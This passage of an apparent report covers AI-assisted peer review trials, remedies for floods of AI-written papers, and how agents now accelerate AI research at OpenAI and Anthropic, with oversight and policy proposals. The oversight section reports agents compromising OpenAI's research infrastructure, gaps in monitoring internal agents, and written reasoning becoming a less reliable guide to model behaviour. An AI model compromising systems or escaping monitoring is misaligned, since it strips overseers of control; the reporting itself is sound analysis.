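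The system cost about 50 cents per review. It helped reviewers express their criticisms, but they still had to do all the reading, and the trial didn't measure whether they caught more errors. On average, reviews selected for feedback grew by only 14 words more than the others.

AAAI went further in late 2025 and had an AI write a full review of each of the 22,977 papers that reached the main review stage. The system assessed each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could search the web for earlier work and run short programs to test the mathematics, and it then criticised and revised its own draft. All the reviews together took less than a day and cost under $1 each, which OpenAI covered. They were clearly labelled as AI-generated, gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewers.

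Biswas and colleagues then asked authors and committee members to rate both kinds of review on a five-point scale. The table shows some of the differences in average ratings.

| Quality of the review | Better reviews | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies technical errors | AI | 0.67 |
| Raises points the reader hadn't considered | AI | 0.61 |
| Suggests improvements to the research design | AI | 0.49 |
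| Avoids overemphasising minor issues | Human | 0.38 |
| Avoids technical errors of its own | Human | 0.22 |

People knew which reviews came from the AI, and those with strong opinions were probably more likely to answer. The ratings also don't measure whether the AI's objections were right. Its known failures include misreading equations and tables, and struggling to tell serious problems from trivial ones. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found something a person would have struggled to catch, but 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

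These results support adding an AI review to the human ones, but not replacing human reviewers. An extra review gives the committee more to read, and many respondents found the AI's reviews too long. The system was given only the paper, so it had little chance of catching faults that appear only in code and logs.

NeurIPS designed a stronger test for its 2026 conference, a trial in which volunteers review some papers alone, some with an AI they can use as they like, and some with an AI and structured guidance. Papers are assigned to these conditions at random. Senior reviewers then assess the reviews without knowing how each was produced, so a label cannot influence their judgment. The trial still measures how good a review seems rather than whether the decision on the paper was right.

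Conferences also have to consider what happens when AI helps with both the paper and the review. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) compared more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three conferences, and at first found what looked like a systematic interaction between AI use in papers and AI use in reviews. If AI-assisted reviews are kinder to all weak papers, and weak papers are more often AI-assisted, these reviews will appear to favour AI-assisted papers even if they treat them no differently from other weak papers.

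### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Who proposes or uses it | Main cost | Who is disadvantaged | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submission caps | arXiv | Slower publication | Groups and students with several papers ready | Submissions still rose in the first month |
| Disclosure of AI use | arXiv, Google DeepMind | Minutes per paper | Honest authors, if reviewers mark them down | Few authors comply |
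| Required code and traces | Avasthi | Time to prepare the files | People with confidential data | Auditors find more faults when they have them |
| Agents that check for errors | Google DeepMind, AAAI | Under $1 per paper, plus time spent on false alarms | Authors of unusual papers | Favourable surveys |
| Payment for replication | Google DeepMind funds tests of some AI-assisted hypotheses | A whole experiment each time | Fields with slow or expensive experiments | Indirect |
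| Interviews for grants | UK Medical Research Council | Time of expert panels | Newcomers | None in DeepMind's essay |

The rise in October doesn't prove that arXiv's cap failed, because part of it came from the month's extra day. The number of papers per day rose by only about 1%, whereas submissions had been growing by nearly 3% a month. One month is too short to tell whether the cap slowed the growth.

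The cap is easy to get around, though. Each paper counts only against the person who submits it, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Avasthi notes that a paper mill, a business that sells fake papers, can do the same. The cap is more likely to hold back a student who wants to post several thesis chapters, or a small laboratory that finishes three papers at once after two years of work. Rejected papers count towards the limit, which discourages authors from submitting anything a moderator might reject.

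Avasthi objects more broadly that volunteers' reading time now determines how much research becomes public. Someone who runs agents overnight may still choose the questions and judge the results, which makes the work legitimate science even if it produces papers quickly. This is a fair criticism of a rule that treats everyone alike. But moderators need relief while arXiv builds better tools, and Boboris calls the cap a stopgap. The social science archive SocArXiv took more drastic action. Its director, Cohen (2026), says it turned away most papers about AI for about three months while it wrote a policy.

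Disclosure takes authors very little effort, but it depends on their honesty. HKUST Library cites a 2025 report that up to 22% of computing papers showed signs of AI use, while a manual check of 200 papers found that only two (1%) disclosed it. Punishments are also hard to enforce. In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for people who submit careless AI-generated work, but Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) reports doubts that its staff could enforce the ban at arXiv's scale. NeurIPS (2026) requires people to write most of the text of its position papers themselves, which is just as hard to enforce.

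Google DeepMind suggests better watermarks in AI-generated text and "Human-AI Interaction Cards", which are short records of the prompts and outputs behind a paper's main insights. A card could describe a chatbot conversation quite well, but it can't replace the full log of a project with hundreds of agent sessions, because the authors would have to pick a few to show.

Avasthi would rather reward authors who provide evidence. Papers that link each claim to data, code and a record of what AI tools did would go through quickly, and others would wait for a closer look. This would let well-documented work avoid the delay, though it wouldn't add reviewing capacity. Hospitals and companies that can't share their data would need another way to qualify, such as an inspection by someone under a confidentiality agreement. Avasthi argues that it would be hard to fabricate convincing records for large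 numbers of fake papers. That may not remain true, because an agent that can invent a result can also write files to match it. Logs on a server that the authors don't control would be harder to fake.

Google DeepMind also wants reviewers to be able to use agents openly. It says many organisations ban this although reviewers widely do it in secret, and it recommends starting with objective tasks such as finding errors. At AAAI's price, checking every paper arXiv received in September would cost at most about $40,000. Following up on the results is the larger burden. If the agent flagged three papers in ten and a moderator needed 15 minutes for each flagged paper, this work would take about 3,000 hours a month. Authors could also run the same agent before submitting and revise until it found no more problems. Some of those revisions would fix real errors, but others would only hide them from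 that agent. Conferences could counter this by keeping some checks private and changing them often.

Replicating a paper gives better evidence than reading it, but replication is far too expensive for most papers. A funder could instead pay to replicate a random sample. If a replication costs $20,000 and the funder picks one paper in 50, the programme adds an average of $400 to the cost of each paper. It would also show what share of a field's findings hold up. Google DeepMind funds tests for some Co-Scientist users, but these validate new ideas rather than replicate published ones. Tests funded by a company also can't replace tests that the company has no part in choosing.

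Google DeepMind reports suggestions that funders rely less on written grant applications and more on the applicant's record and team. Polished text no longer shows much about the quality of the research, and an agent can tailor an application to a funder's criteria and recent winners. The UK's Medical Research Council has brought back interviews for shortlisted applicants. An interview can show whether applicants understand their own plan, but DeepMind warns that such changes may favour experienced scientists and raise costs. If six panel members each spend an hour on each of 100 applicants, the interviews take 600 hours of their time. The funder still has to draw up the shortlist from written applications, so interviews don't reduce the number of applications it has to read.

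Laboratories that run many experiments can reduce the load on reviewers by publishing the results together. Avasthi defends sharing small, unfinished results, such as a failed analysis or a minor change to a method, because they can save another group months of work. Such results don't each need their own paper. A laboratory could deposit all 910 runs of a search, including the failures, as one table with the code, and write a single paper about what it learned. Other researchers could then look up any run, and reviewers would have one submission to read.

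## Supervising agents that do AI research

Much of the research that agents do on AI never becomes a paper. The companies that run the agents use the results in their own products and keep the methods secret, so no journal reviews the work.

AI research also moves faster than most science, because testing an idea usually means running a program and reading a score. If an agent finds a better way to train models, the company can use it to train that agent's successor, which may then find improvements more quickly. The agent's faults could carry over to its successor too. The Decoder reports Anthropic's warning that if AI came to build its successors without people, rare cases of models pursuing aims their makers didn't intend, known as misalignment, could become more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control.

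### How much of the work agents do

In mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, the agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent time a day, and one in ten used more than $7,000. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though OpenAI's computing power had also grown a great deal. OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

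People still do nearly all of the high-level planning at OpenAI, and they often have to step in to help agents with their work. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, but they failed 75% of complex coding tasks that involved running trained models.

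Anthropic's figures are similar. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By September, Claude was "leading" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, by the company's own classification (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their week to read everything their agents wrote, so employees build tools to monitor the agents instead.

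Most of these numbers measure activity, and an agent doesn't get the same amount done in an hour as a person does. A test that stays the same from year to year is more informative. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 its best model made the program three times as fast, and by April 2026 a newer one made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

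Anthropic also tested judgement by finding 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showing various models the work up to that point, and asking them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each model's suggestion with what the researcher did. It preferred the suggestion of the best model from November 2025 51% of the time, and that of the best model from April 2026 64% of the time. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, the models may still have worse judgement than researchers overall. But the improvement over five months is a reason to doubt that human judgement will stay better than AI's for ten years, as Agrawal and colleagues assume.

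### How much faster one laboratory has become

The best-known estimate of the overall effect comes from METR, the organisation behind the programmer trials, whose staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The main public evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

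The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used these findings to estimate that AI alone had sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times the historical pace (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). A simple calculation gives the same answer, since 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is 0.72, which brings the total to 1.72.

Both inputs are uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of the overall pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where agents do best.

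Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

where compute means computing power. If agents make researchers four times as productive, the company has good reason to give them four times the compute to test their ideas. The extra compute then accounts for 45% of the gain (measured in logarithms), which leaves agents with 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%. The table shows what this would do to the estimate.

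| Overall pace | Share of the acceleration due to AI | Pace with AI's contribution alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.7 |
| 1.9 | 44% | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | 44% | 1.2 |

Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, not from records of its spending. METR is confident that growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but compute for experiments is a separate budget. The dispute is also partly about credit, because Anthropic might not have bought the extra compute if agents hadn't given it more ideas to test.

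Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why even a doubling of overall progress would be a large effect. Capabilities grow through bigger training runs as well as better methods. To double overall progress without faster growth in training compute, researchers would have to improve methods two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, that takes four to nine times as much labour, because progress in methods then grows with the square root of labour. Good ideas also run out sooner, so Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast.

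Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. She notes that Anthropic's staff report a similar gain of about twelvefold. Such self-reports are weak support, because programmers in METR's own trial badly misjudged their speed. As recently as April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold gain very unlikely. Either researchers became much faster within a few months, or the estimate of a doubling is too high.

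Lifland and colleagues also forecast when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They ran their existing model many times with different assumptions and kept the runs that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, which gave a median date of February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later. Extending recent progress in a straight line gives July to September 2027, and extending the gains that staff report gives mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect a company to reach this point in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development.

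Several methods point to roughly the same year, but most of them rely on METR's study or Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The group's most aggressive forecast in August also gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. The forecasters haven't settled on why the model was wrong, so its new dates deserve considerable caution, although certainty may come only after the acceleration has happened.

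### Whether computing power sets a limit

AI researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, but their experiments need chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes compute used for experiments from compute used to run agents and train the final model. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips may therefore have to run fewer experiments in order to run another thousand agents.

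How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. A researcher might choose experiments more carefully or learn from smaller ones, but at some point she has to test the idea at scale. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution from the weak-links models, for research compute and labour. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how the companies responded to prices:

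ln(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

Over the period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that wages shrank as a share of their research spending. This gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, so a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with about 2.6% more compute per employee. On this estimate, labour and compute replace each other easily, and a shortage of chips would not stop agents from speeding up research.

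Whitfill and Wu's other version counts experiments on models close in size to the company's largest, instead of raw compute. A company can run roughly

research compute ÷ training compute

of these at a time. Each calculation became cheaper, but the largest models grew so quickly that the price of a near-full-size experiment rose faster than wages. Wages still made up a shrinking share of spending. If companies spend a larger share of their money on something as it gets more expensive, they can't easily do without it. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

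The estimates differ because one is based on the falling price of compute and the other on the rising cost of experiments. The data are too limited to show which is right, since there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-full-size experiments therefore never changes in their data, so the second estimate in effect depends only on how the number of employees changed with prices. The idea behind that estimate is sensible, but a value of −0.10 is very weak evidence for it.

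Whether AI could improve itself explosively without more chips depends partly on σ. In Whitfill and Wu's model, λ is the exponent for research effort and φ is the exponent for the effect of earlier discoveries. If σ is above 1, explosive progress requires φ + λ to exceed 1, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, φ alone must exceed 1, which they find implausible because progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers.

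Tadepalli's formula has a σ of exactly 1, which lies between the two estimates. With the same compute, four times the labour gives 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times the progress, and a hundred times the labour gives about 12.6 times. Progress keeps rising as labour is added, but the fixed compute makes it rise more slowly.

A laboratory can also get more from its chips by experimenting on small models, if the results carry over to full-size ones. The compute for one full-size experiment is enough for a thousand experiments on models a thousandth of the size. Results don't always carry over, as Anthropic found when it tried a method from its nine-agent study on a full-size model.

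More recent evidence is mixed. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Even if experiments and labour are poor substitutes for each other, a company may see no bottleneck until it can no longer buy more chips.

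### The oversight that exists

Companies do most of the supervision themselves. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), OpenAI reports that it monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for success) of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. METR reported the same month that outside testers had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the reasoning that models write out is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing.

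Companies can also stop the work. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it restricted Astra again. Over the following week, compute for experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. To slow AI research as a whole, a government would therefore have to limit total research compute, as Tadepalli's argument also suggests, or restrict what companies may use it for.

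Outside reviewers can challenge a company's conclusions. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more favorable to the company's August report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. According to Cotra, the threshold is met when the pace of progress is twice the fastest sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. She thinks Anthropic has passed it, while the company says it may do so imminently.

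Readers can't check METR's verdict on the speed-up. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, since publishing a faster research method would spread it. METR was at least able to disclose that the redactions affected its main evidence. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to go further by embedding evaluators from several outside organisations, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors.

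The American government has begun to ask for something similar. Reuters reported in December 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The deadlines implement voluntary commitments the companies made at the White House in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply. If companies can redact as much as Anthropic did, the public will learn the auditors' opinions but little of the evidence behind them.

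### What researchers in the loop can achieve

People disagree about whether keeping human researchers involved in AI research would make it safer. Weston and Foerster argue that co-improvement gives people more chances to steer, and they also expect it to be faster. Others expect people to slow the work down. Human code review has already become the bottleneck inside Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

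A slow human check could be useful if progress is dangerously fast, but people would have to keep a large share of the work. By Amdahl's law, if agents did their share instantly, people would have to keep half of the original work to limit the speed-up to a factor of two. Companies are unlikely to do that just to slow progress, and as agents' judgement improves, they will have more reason to hand over the remaining tasks, which would end the check.

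The delay could still be valuable if researchers used it to make the next models safer. Anthropic thinks research judgement may be just another skill AI will acquire. It wants companies in several countries to have a way to slow down together and verify that the others are doing so, because it argues that if one company paused alone, another would take the lead. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make an automated researcher safe.

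OpenAI's pause in training in July is the best evidence that people have real control today. Its staff still decide what to study and whether to scale, pause or release a model. But they stopped training only after the agents had done damage. To stop in time, they would have had to notice the problem earlier, which gets harder as agents produce more than people can read. Researchers therefore have real control over the direction of the work but much weaker control over its details. They will probably keep control over the direction only if their company accepts a competitive disadvantage or its competitors face the same limits.

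### Proposals for governments

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has published 23 proposals to prepare the United States for more automated AI research. Clark, in *Import AI 468*, lists the seven aims behind them:

- make automated AI research more transparent
- improve the government's ability to understand it and respond
- develop a strategy for managing the risks that speeds up defensive and commercial uses of AI
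- develop technology for verifying what AI developers are doing
- make society more resilient to AI
- extend the American lead in AI, to gain time for managing the risks
- keep options open for international cooperation

Some of these would help governments move compute and staff from building stronger models to applying existing ones, or to research on making automation safer. That could slow the feedback from one generation of agents to the next without shutting laboratories down. Transparency and verification would help whichever side is right about keeping people involved, since a company is more likely to accept slow human checks if it can confirm that its rivals use them too.

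Extending the American lead is harder to defend. A lead provides extra time only if the companies that hold it slow down, and a country that is behind may respond by speeding up.

Transparency also has a drawback, according to *Racing to Ruin*, an economic model that Clark describes. Two firms develop a technology that becomes more likely to cause a disaster as it advances. If neither trusts the other to behave rationally, they race until the disaster happens. With moderate trust, they may stop early or race to the end, and better monitoring can at first make stopping early less likely, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Once detection is fast enough, early stopping becomes stable again. The model leaves out governments, and real companies are harder to predict than its two firms. But it suggests that an occasional audit may not persuade rivals to slow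 down together, and that they would need to find out quickly if one of them started again.
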